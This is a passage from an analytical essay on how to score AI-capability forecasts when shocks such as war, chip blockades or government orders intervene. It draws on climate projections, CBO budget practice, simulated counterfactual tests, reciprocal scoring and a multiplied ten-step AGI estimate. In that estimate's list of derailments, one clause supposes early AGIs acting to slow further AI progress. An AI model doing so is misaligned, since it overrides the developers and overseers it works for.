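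The best-known case is the 1988 warming projection by James Hansen and his colleagues. They called Scenario B, one of its three scenarios, "perhaps the most plausible". It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the actual forcing. The model's warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

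The formula assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, however fast the forcing changes. This is roughly true when forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature. It fails after a sudden change because the oceans respond slowly, so Hausfather and colleagues left volcanic eruptions out of ΔF. Hansen's Scenario C also shows the problem. In that scenario, forcing stopped growing after 2000. It failed the corrected test, although Scenarios A and B from the same model passed. Presumably the simulated ocean was still responding to earlier forcing, so warming continued without any new forcing for the formula to divide it by.

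That is a serious limitation for AI forecasts, since most shocks are sudden. If a blockade stopped the supply of new chips, researchers would keep finding better ways to use the old ones, and progress per new chip would look very high. Rerunning the forecaster's full model would avoid the assumption of proportionality, but it would give the right answer only if the model included the delay between a change in chip supply and its effect on progress.

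### McKitrick's objection

In a post on the blog Climate Etc., the economist Ross McKitrick argues that the regressions make the results look more precise than they are. He tested both series and found that temperature returns to a steady trend after each disturbance, while forcing is nonstationary, meaning that it drifts without a fixed trend to return to. A multiple of a drifting series would drift too, so he concludes that temperature can't be a linear function of forcing. Regressing one on the other can then produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

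McKitrick instead regressed yearly changes in temperature on yearly changes in forcing for the projections from 1988 onwards. The models still didn't differ significantly from the observations, but the intervals were so wide that they included zero, negative and implausibly high values. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models this way.

Hausfather and colleagues seem not to have published a direct reply. They could answer that yearly temperatures contain a lot of random weather, which can make the tests McKitrick used miss a drift. The link between forcing and temperature also has a basis in physics and doesn't depend on a regression. But neither answer shows how wide the intervals should be, and McKitrick makes a good point about short records. Even by Hausfather and colleagues' own method, the corrected skill score for a 2001 projection could be anywhere from −0.13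 to 0.98.

McKitrick also objects that they left the effects of volcanoes and of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, in the temperature record. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet around 1992, near the start of the test period for Hansen's projection, which made the later warming look faster. When McKitrick removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed trend from 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade. Scenario B, at 0.28°C per decade, was significantly too warm by his test only after this adjustment. The two versions of the observed trend didn't differ significantly, so this isn't strong evidence against Hansen's model. But the choice of which disturbances to remove can decide whether a forecast passes, so a scorer should make that choice before seeing its effect.

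### Removing the estimated effect of a shock

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the federal government's revenue, spending and deficit. Its projections leave out future changes in law, so they have something like a no-shock clause for legislation. Congress passes new laws every year, so CBO would learn little about its accuracy if it cancelled every projection that a new law affected.

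Instead, it adds the estimated effects of the new laws to the old projection and compares the result with what happened. It uses the estimates made around the time each law passed, even if later evidence shows they were wrong. Any mistake about the cost of a law therefore counts as an error in the adjusted projection. This rule is sensible because an estimate made before the outcome is known can't have been chosen to make the projection look more accurate.

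CBO (2026) applied this method to its June 2024 projection for fiscal year 2025. The table shows the errors that remained after CBO added the effects of new laws.

| | Error | Error excluding customs duties |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $334 billion too low | $216 billion too low |
| Spending | $121 billion too low | $121 billion too low |
| Deficit | $214 billion too high | $95 billion too high |
| Deficit error as a share of GDP | 0.7% | 0.3% |

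Over the previous four decades, the average error for the deficit was 1.1% of GDP, so this was a fairly good year by either measure.

The right-hand column leaves out customs duties because of the 2025 tariffs. The administration raised tariffs without a new law, and customs duties brought in $195 billion, compared with the $76 billion CBO had projected. CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions either, but by convention it counts their effects as projection errors because they can be hard to separate from everything else. Leaving out customs duties is a simple adjustment, but it doesn't remove the tariffs' indirect effects, such as those on income and corporate taxes.

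To treat an AI forecast this way, a scorer would have to estimate how long a shock delayed progress. The model clause for the running example does this crudely, by moving the deadline back one day for each day of a short interruption. For a longer interruption, suppose a forecaster gave the milestone a 0.25 chance by the end of 2028, 0.40 by the end of 2029 and 0.50 by the end of 2030. In January 2028 a government order stops the training of new models, and a panel estimates that it will delay progress by one year. The scorer then treats the end of 2030 as if it were the end of 2029 and uses the forecaster's probability for 2029, which is 0.40.

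| Estimated delay | Probability used for 2030 | Brier score if reached | Brier score if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One year | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Two years | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

A forecaster who expects to miss would like the panel to estimate that the shock delayed AI by two years. The panel should therefore follow CBO's practice and make its estimate soon after the shock begins, although an early estimate may not be accurate. CBO has a large staff and many similar past laws to draw on, and its estimates are in dollars, so it can add them to a budget. Nobody has comparable experience estimating how much a war delays AI, and a panel could easily be wrong by a year.

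### Worlds that researchers can replay

In a computer simulation, researchers can save a world, change one thing and run it again to see what would have happened.

When analysts review a failure, they often conclude that another method would have prevented it. That is a counterfactual forecast, and IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, noted that there had been little research on whether such conclusions are usually right. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes an IARPA programme in which hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. IARPA used simulations because "we can't re-run history in the real world".

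*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, compares ways of combining team members' forecasts about counterfactual scenarios. Each team of three people studied one of five simulations, which included the games Stratego and Hanabi. Over six days, a team spent 12 hours on 18 questions, six about each of three scenarios. Using each member's earlier forecasts along with the final one helped most, improving the score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019.

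These differences are tiny and come without margins of error. Still, given the second one, a scorer should be cautious about assuming that good forecasters are also the best judges of what would have happened under different circumstances.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a test of this kind for AI models, based on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. The model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers. They distinguish three kinds of forecast, which correspond to the three probabilities in the running example.

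| Kind of forecast | How the simulation settles it | Equivalent for an AI milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, P(Y) | Continue the game | Unconditional forecast |
| Observational, P(Y \| X) | Collect many games and look at those in which X happened by itself | No-shock forecast |
| Interventional, P(Y \| do(X)) | Change the saved game so that X is true, then continue it | Counterfactual forecast |

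The "do" in the last row is standard notation for making something true instead of waiting for it to happen. Real-world tests normally can't settle these forecasts, because only one history occurs. The published test doesn't yet include the observational forecasts, so it can't measure how well models distinguish a world that happened to avoid a shock from one where somebody prevented it.

Lee and colleagues tried two interventions, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine language models from 2025 each made one forecast without knowing about the change and another after learning of it. For both interventions, every model's second forecast was on average closer to what happened in the changed game. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

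They also checked whether a model was reacting only to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. So the model responded to the content of the condition, but this check doesn't show that it responded correctly, because a higher Brier score is worse.

Simulated worlds are also useful for studying rare disasters, because researchers can generate as many as they want. In an analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, about half of the treasuries were below the model's 10th percentile forecast by turns 240 to 270. If the model's forecasts had been well calibrated, only a tenth would have been.

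Lee and colleagues also suggest replaying the same world many times with different random events and comparing each forecast with how often the predicted event occurred. This would remove much of the luck from scoring. If developers reached a milestone in 50 of 100 replays, a forecast of 0.5 would have no error and one of 0.7 would have a squared error of 0.04. With a single history, the 0.7 forecast would beat the 0.5 forecast half the time.

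The main assumption is that skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world. Lee and colleagues say it may not, because Freeciv is simplified, its rules are fixed and its computer opponents don't adapt as people would. They describe the intervention tests as demonstrations. In a pilot with ten human participants, the average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with their scores on a test using real events, which is some evidence that the skill transfers. The correlation was 0.63 for turn 90 but only 0.17, and not statistically significant, for turn 210.

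Even if the skill transferred perfectly, a scorer could use the test only to judge how far to trust a forecaster in general. The scorer still couldn't determine whether AI developers would have reached the milestone without the war in 2028. That would require simulating the AI industry, and the answer would be only as accurate as the simulation.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

When nobody can observe the answer, a scorer can still compare a forecast with those of skilled forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get.

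The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. In Karger and colleagues' theoretical model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about a prize for matching the others, with weight π. She does best to report

(α × her own estimate + π × her guess about the others' forecast) / (α + π)

If she has no reason to think the other team is biased, she expects its estimate to match her own, so she reports what she believes. But if she believes 0.5, expects the other team to say 0.7 and cares equally about both aims, she will report 0.6. The more she cares about the prize, the closer her report moves to 0.7.

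Forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero. But if everybody knows that one of them, Anna, always does careful research, and expects careful research to lead to the same answer, the others have to do the research too if they want to win. A forecaster might also ignore something only she knows, because the other team won't have taken it into account. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

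Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would later be known. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in an earlier tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows the median errors on a standardised scale.

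| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, rewarding people for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding accuracy. On the full range, it worked slightly less well, and the difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts that nobody can ever check, because these questions resolved within a month.

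The second study came closer to that problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. They were to assume that each policy began immediately and that everything else stayed the same. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by how many deaths each would prevent in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

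The teams agreed with each other but forecast too few deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020, with no new policy, was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Someone who correctly forecast 379,000 for 2020 would have lost money by disagreeing with a median near 280,000. The teams may have been more accurate about the policies' effects, since an error in the total can cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from another. Later studies supported some of their rankings, such as ranking contact tracing low, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the most effective single policy.

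Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios as well. In the running example, the scorer could ask two teams how likely the milestone would have been by 2030 if something had prevented the war. If their median is 0.45, she then gives each original forecast p its expected Brier score, treating 0.45 as the correct probability. That score is (p − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55.

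| Probability the scorer treats as correct | Expected score of the 0.5 forecast | Expected score of the 0.95 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The 0.5 forecast does better whenever the probability is below 0.725, halfway between the two forecasts. So the teams can be quite inaccurate and still rank these two people correctly. But if the true probability was 0.90 and everyone on both teams underestimated AI, the scorer would prefer the wrong forecaster. The 2016 survey of AI researchers showed that this is a realistic danger. Recruiting more people who have read the same papers wouldn't remove the error. A scorer could guard against it by choosing one team from outside the AI field and publishing the two medians separately.

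### What it would take to rerun an AI forecast

Of the four methods, putting actual inputs into the forecaster's model makes the most use of her own reasoning. Suppose she predicts AI capability from computing power and research effort. After a war, the scorer could enter the amounts that remained and check whether the model predicts the progress developers still made. If it does, the scorer has some reason to trust its prediction for a world without the war.

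The second step needs the numbers of chips and researchers that developers would have had in peacetime, which nobody has observed. The scorer can use the forecaster's own assumptions for these, but should first compare them with the record before the war. If computing power was already growing at half the rate she expected, the war didn't cause that part of the shortfall. The scorer should excuse only the errors that the shock caused, whereas Hausfather and colleagues excused every error in forcing because they wanted to test only the physics.

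This works only if the forecaster publishes the model in a form that other people can run, along with its settings and the units of each input. If she also adjusts the model's results using her own judgment, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters do, she has to state the adjustment as a rule, such as "ten percentage points below the model's figure". Otherwise, a rerun would test the model without that judgment.

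The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a simple relation that shows how the calculation might go. It compares estimates of the computing power used to train AI models with the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its data, ten times as much computing power goes with tasks about five times as long (more exactly, 10^0.694 times). Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to grow a hundredfold in four years, but a war limits the growth to tenfold.

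| Growth in training computing power | Predicted growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 100 times, as she assumed | 24 times |
| 10 times, as outsiders estimate after the war | 4.9 times |
| 3.3 times, if that estimate is three times too high | 2.3 times |

If task length grew fivefold, her original forecast of 24 times was far off, but the rerun makes her model look almost perfect. But if computing power really grew only 3.3 times, the model underestimated progress by half, and the faulty record hid the mistake. If the record were off by the same proportion every year, the error would do less harm because it would cancel out when calculating the growth rate.

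Errors of this size are plausible. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

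The reaction shows how outsiders make such estimates. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. He then roughly halved his estimate of the hardware after changing his assumptions about arithmetic precision, chip utilization and the amount of training text. Several combinations of these assumptions would fit the public facts. As he pointed out, Kaplan's figure covers "most" models, so outsiders still don't know the figure for any particular model. Similar confusion had arisen before. Willison (2025) published a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model.

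Companies could solve much of this problem by publishing their records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it divides its computing power and how much of its AI research is done by AI, both of which would be valuable inputs for a rerun. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. But companies are most likely to stop publishing such figures in a war, when a government might classify everything about AI. A forecaster who relies on them could ask an outside evaluator to keep a confidential copy.

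Even perfect records would not be enough if the relation between inputs and capability changed. The response of temperature to forcing depends on physics that stays the same from decade to decade, whereas AI researchers keep trying to get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which get extra training, using rewards, in working through problems step by step. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI estimates that this extra training for one version of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the computing power used for the original training of GPT-4o, but brought far larger gains per operation. A model fitted to data from before 2024 would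 not have predicted the faster progress, whether or not a shock occurred.

Kaplan's figures show the same change inside one company. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A forecaster who relied only on first-stage results would have predicted no improvement.

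Fitting the relation to past data is also a problem because computing power and research knowledge have grown together. The fivefold gain in task length for each tenfold increase in computing power probably includes the effect of better methods discovered in the same years. The rerun would therefore predict too little progress if a war cut off chips but left researchers at work, and it might predict too much if the war also drew researchers away. The forecaster needs to estimate the effect of each input separately, which is possible only from cases where one changed without the other, such as a company that improved its models while its supply of chips stayed the same.

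A scorer can test whether the relation is stable before a shock occurs. Each year, she can enter the latest recorded inputs into the model and compare its prediction with the systems developers have built. If the model was accurate for the three years before a war, she has a reasonable case for using it to estimate what would have happened in the fourth year without the war. If she has had to change a setting every year to keep it accurate, she would do better to cancel the score.

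## Forecasting the shock as well

Rerunning a forecast takes a lot of work, and the scorer can start only after a shock has cancelled the score. If the forecaster also gives a probability that a shock will happen, the scorer can score that probability whether or not one does.

### One forecast with three cases

In the running example, the forecaster would publish a joint forecast with probabilities of 0.40 for a shock, 0.30 for no shock with the milestone reached by 2030, and 0.30 for no shock without the milestone. One of the three cases must happen, and her log score depends only on the probability she gave to that case.

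If no shock occurs and developers reach the milestone, she scores −log 0.30. Because 0.30 is 0.6 × 0.5, this score splits into two parts:

−log 0.30 = −log 0.6 − log 0.5 = 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20

The 0.51 is her score for giving a 0.6 chance to no shock, and the 0.69 is the ordinary log score of her no-shock forecast. If a shock occurs, she scores −log 0.40, or 0.92. The formula automatically leaves out her no-shock forecast of 0.5 in that case, but somebody still has to decide whether a shock occurred.

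The table compares her with a forecaster who thinks shocks are very unlikely and with the one who gave the milestone a 0.95 chance if no shock occurs.

| Chance of a shock | Chance of the milestone if no shock | Score after a shock | Score if no shock and milestone | Score if no shock and no milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
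| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 3.51 |

If the scorer only cancelled scores after a shock, the forecasters in the first two rows would always tie. With joint forecasts, the one who gave war a probability of 0.05 receives a penalty of 3.00 if war occurs. If the true chance of a shock is 0.4, her expected score is 0.56 worse than that of the forecaster in the first row. But the forecasters in the first and last rows still tie after a shock, so joint forecasts don't show which of them understood AI better.

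Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, derive this split for any set of outcomes a scorer cares about, such as large financial losses. They also explain that the cancelled part of the score depends only on the ratios between the probabilities inside the set. It therefore can't distinguish a forecast of 0.30 and 0.30 from one of 0.475 and 0.475.

Keeping the probability of the condition also helps identify the better forecaster. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in simulations and on data about stock losses, inflation and temperatures. Tests that kept this probability were generally better at separating good forecasts from bad ones. However, those tests used long series of outcomes, whereas a forecast for 2030 has only one.

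### Why the Brier score doesn't split

The Brier score for three cases is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. After a shock, the forecaster in the first row scores 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.60² = 0.54. The forecaster who said 0.95 gave the cases probabilities of 0.40, 0.57 and 0.03, so he scores 0.60² + 0.57² + 0.03² = 0.69. His score is worse because of his view of AI, which couldn't be tested because of the shock.

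Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, found a related problem in betting markets. In his design, anyone can change the market's forecast by agreeing to receive the score of the new forecast and pay the score of the old one. Suppose the market starts with the probabilities from the running example, and a trader bets only on the milestone given no shock, raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.95. Under the log rule, the chance of a shock stays at 0.40. Under the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score, it rises to about 0.47, even if the trader knows nothing about war. Hanson proves that with three or more cases, only the log rule avoids this side effect.

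A scorer who prefers the Brier score can instead score the two questions separately and add the results. In the running example, the total is 0.36 if a shock occurs. If none occurs, it is 0.41, with 0.16 from the shock question and 0.25 from the AI question. Holzmann and Klar prove that adding any strictly proper score for the condition also gives the forecaster an incentive to report the condition's probability honestly. A scorer who cares mainly about AI could therefore give the shock score a tenth of its usual weight.

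*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) applies a similar method to dates. It leaves the forecast unchanged up to the date when the records stop, and combines all later dates into a single outcome. Suppose a war begins at the end of 2028 and developers haven't reached the milestone. Someone who had given the milestone a 0.25 chance of being reached by then gets a log score of −log 0.75, or 0.29, while someone who had given it 0.80 gets 1.61. The method uses evidence from before the war that cancellation would throw away. But if fast AI progress makes war more likely, as in the two-world example, the score no longer reliably rewards an honest forecast of what would happen without shocks.

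Joint forecasts also don't stop an influential forecaster from provoking a shock. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.5 could report 0.9, alarm the government and raise the chance of a shock from 0.4 to 0.9. If she also reports the correct chance of a shock, her expected joint log score improves from 1.09 to 0.45, because it is easier to predict whether a shock will happen when its chance is 0.9 than when it is 0.4.

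### A 2023 forecast in ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) show how much explicit shock estimates can change a forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay written for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is used on a large scale. Their technical estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but few AI forecasts include such explicit estimates of shocks.

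The essay lists ten steps, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed, and multiplies them.

| Technical step | Probability | Derailment to avoid | Probability of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Regulation by humans | 70% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Delay caused by AI | 90% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | War | 70% |
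| Cheap, good robots | 60% | Pandemics | 90% |
| Far more chips and power | 46% | Severe depression | 95% |
| All five | 1.1% | All five | 38% |

The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%. Without the derailments it would be about 1.1%, so most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps. A reader who thought those steps were certain would get 38% from the same derailment estimates.

The 38% is the chance that no shock delays transformative AGI past the deadline, not the chance that no shock occurs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would cause that much delay. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails progress, which leaves the 70% in the table. They gave a depression a 10% chance and assumed that half of depressions would cause too much delay. "Delay caused by AI" covers early AGIs that act to slow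 further progress or advise humans to do so.

A scorer can check whether a severe war happened, but not whether it pushed AGI past 2043, because that requires estimating when AGI would have arrived without the war. A forecaster who wants the shock part scored should therefore publish the 40% chance of a severe war separately from the 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043. Even the 40% is hard to score, because it assumes a world already on course for transformative AGI.

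That assumption is also why the war estimate is so high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards roughly 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war before they allowed for AI progress. They then raised the risk because a country whose rival is close to AGI could expect to lose its export markets and military power, and might have little time to react. They also expected regulation to become more likely, because people would fear for their jobs and governments would worry about national security. They expected progress in AI and biotechnology to make engineered pandemics more likely and natural ones less dangerous.

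They were right to adjust the risks in this way. In the two-world example, the milestone has a 0.50 chance if nothing interrupted research, and the overall chance of no shock is 0.57. Multiplying these gives 0.29, but the true chance of reaching the milestone with no shock is 0.23, because the fast world, where the milestone is most likely, also has the most shocks.

### Is multiplying ten steps a trick?

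Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps gives a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss two ways this can mislead. The list may leave out other routes to the same result, or the later probabilities may not fully account for success in the earlier steps. They cite Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chance in the sixth should be well above 50%.

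They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that they did adjust for earlier successes. For example, their estimate for chip production would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed progress towards AGI. They also used nearly the same steps to forecast transformative AGI by 2100 and got 41%, so the method can produce high probabilities.

The 41% is a fair response to the objection that the method always gives tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 were fully conditional. The fifth technical step assumes a huge expansion of chip production, which would probably include many factories outside Taiwan. Most of the 40% war risk comes from Taiwan, whose factories would matter less after such an expansion.

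The list also treats large events only as obstacles, but some could help. A war could start a crash programme to build AGI, and an expensive early AGI could make the discoveries needed for a cheap one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered rapid self-acceleration unlikely because steam engines, electricity and computer chips all took decades to have their full effect. But in their model, nearly 99% of futures fail on the technical steps. If an unexpected boost made even 1% of those futures succeed, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Removing all five derailments would raise it only to 1.1%.

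### Shocks that come together

A joint forecast needs the probability of at least one shock, which depends on how the different kinds are linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an event with a 1% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening within 20 years. With five independent risks of this size, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The chance would be only 18% if the five always happened together, and 91% if no two could happen in the same 20 years. Each one's separate risk is the same in all three cases.

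Real shocks probably fall somewhere between being independent and always occurring together, because wars and pandemics can cause depressions. Suppose a quarter of 20-year periods are turbulent, and each of the five shocks has a 50% chance of occurring in a turbulent period and a 7.6% chance in a calm one. Each shock still has an overall chance of about 18%, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% if they were independent to 49%, because more periods have several shocks and more have none.

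This affects the ten-step forecast as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimate for depressions on history, counting one that slowed technology in about 200 years. But to multiply the steps together, they need the chance of a depression in a world that has already avoided war and pandemics, which is presumably lower. At the extreme, derailments from regulation and war would always occur together, and the other three would occur only alongside them. The chance of avoiding all five would then be 70% instead of 38%, and the final forecast would be 0.7% instead of 0.4%.

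A forecaster can check her numbers against two limits. The probability of at least one shock can't be lower than that of the most likely shock or higher than the sum of the probabilities of all the shocks. If she gives a war a probability of 0.15 and a government order 0.20, her overall probability must be at least 0.20, and any amount above 0.35 must come from other shocks.

### How likely are particular shocks?

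Published estimates of these risks go out of date quickly. The forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected date from 2008 to 2023. In May 2023, Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 5% by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The first of those dates has passed without an invasion.

The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported that US officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. The reasons include military delays and China's hopes for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. China may consider force afterwards if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again.

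"Unlikely" can't be scored, because it could mean 2% or 30%. But the report is useful for timing. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of war at 1% in 2027 and 4% in each of the next three years, which comes to 12% by the end of 2030. Spreading that 12% evenly would give the right risk for a milestone due at the end of 2030, but for one due at the end of 2027 it would give 3.3% instead of 1%.

For the other shocks, long-run averages are a reasonable starting point. The table converts older figures from the essay to a four-year period, assuming constant risk.

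| Event | Older estimate | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza | 1% a year | 4% |
| Severe depression | 0.5% a year | 2% |
| China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths | 14% in five years | 11% |

The last estimate is the median of six superforecasters' forecasts in July 2021. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%. None of these events exactly matches the model clause. For example, a conflict with 100 deaths might leave the chip factories running, and world output could fall 5% without a pandemic or a war.

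To get from 17% to the 0.40 in the running example, the forecaster would need to give about a 28% chance to everything else on her list, mainly government orders. Past events are little help in estimating that chance, and the US order of June 2026 was too short to count under the clause. A forecaster could defend 5% or 30%, so this is probably the number she most needs to publish and explain.

### Which forecast to publish

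One reason to make separate no-shock forecasts is that people who study computing power and algorithms may know little about war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they aren't experts on it. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks its forecasts are more informative without a guess about slowdowns.

A government deciding whether to restrict AI also needs a forecast that assumes no restrictions but still allows for other shocks. An unconditional forecast is confusing for this purpose because it already includes a guess about the government's own decision. A clause that rules out every shock excludes too much, since the government can't prevent a pandemic by choosing not to regulate.

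Most other planners can't choose which shocks occur. Suppose a university could spend $40 million on new courses that would save it $100 million if developers reach the milestone by 2030, and nothing otherwise. With the no-shock forecast of 0.50, the expected saving is $50 million, so the courses look worthwhile. But the unconditional probability is 0.34, which makes the expected saving $34 million, less than the courses cost. Relying on the no-shock forecast would lead the university to spend too much, even if every number behind the forecast were correct.

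A no-shock clause can also hide how little a forecast covers. A forecast might give an event a 0.50 chance if no major shock occurs. If the chance of a shock is 0.05, the clause hardly matters, but if it is 0.80, the forecast has only a 0.20 chance of applying. Readers who see only the 0.50 can't tell these cases apart.

The Bank of England compromises by publishing fan charts, which show the range of likely growth and inflation in coloured bands. Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, point out that these charts describe only the central 90% of outcomes. The charts give a one-in-ten chance that the outcome will fall outside the bands, but don't show how far outside. Mitchell and Weale fitted distributions of this kind to the Bank's past errors in forecasting growth. These distributions changed much less after shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic than distributions fitted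 to every error in full, and they outperformed the Bank's official forecasts.

An AI forecaster could similarly give a 90% chance that the milestone will arrive between two dates, without saying how the remaining 10% is distributed. She wouldn't need a judge to decide what counts as a shock. She also couldn't excuse every miss, because over many forecasts only about a tenth of the outcomes should fall outside her ranges. However, the score would treat a miss caused by a war the same as one caused by a mistake about AI.

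Most AI forecasts are better published as separate numbers. The forecaster in the running example can give 0.40 for a shock, 0.50 for the milestone without one and 0.10 for the milestone with one, and readers can calculate the milestone's overall probability of 0.34 themselves. Scorers should also report the shock and AI parts of her score separately, since a single war could otherwise outweigh years of good forecasts about AI. If a headline has room for only one number, it should be 0.34, because many readers will miss or ignore the no-shock clause.

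## Combining forecasters who expect different shocks

Knowing the chance each forecaster gives a shock also matters when someone combines several no-shock forecasts into one. Suppose forecaster A gives a 0.9 chance of no shock by 2030, and gives the milestone a 0.3 chance if none occurs. Forecaster B puts the same two chances at 0.3 and 0.8. An editor who trusts them equally wants to publish a single no-shock forecast.

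### Two ways to average

The editor could average 0.3 and 0.8, which gives 0.55, or she could average the whole forecasts first and then apply the no-shock condition.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.400 |
| No shock, milestone reached | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.255 |
| No shock, milestone not reached | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.345 |

In the linear pool, no shock has a probability of 0.60, so the probability of the milestone given no shock is 0.255/0.60, or 0.425.

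In general, if forecaster i has weight wᵢ, gives no shock a probability hᵢ and gives the milestone a probability qᵢ if there is none, the linear pool's no-shock forecast is

Σ wᵢhᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢhᵢ

Each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the probability she gave that the condition would hold. In the example, A's share of the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

With equal starting weights, the difference between the two answers is the covariance of h and q across forecasters, divided by the average h. Here that is −0.075/0.60, or −0.125. The difference disappears if everyone agrees on the chance of a shock, or if opinions about shocks are unrelated to opinions about AI. It is large when the people who expect shocks also expect fast progress.

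### Should views on shocks affect the weights?

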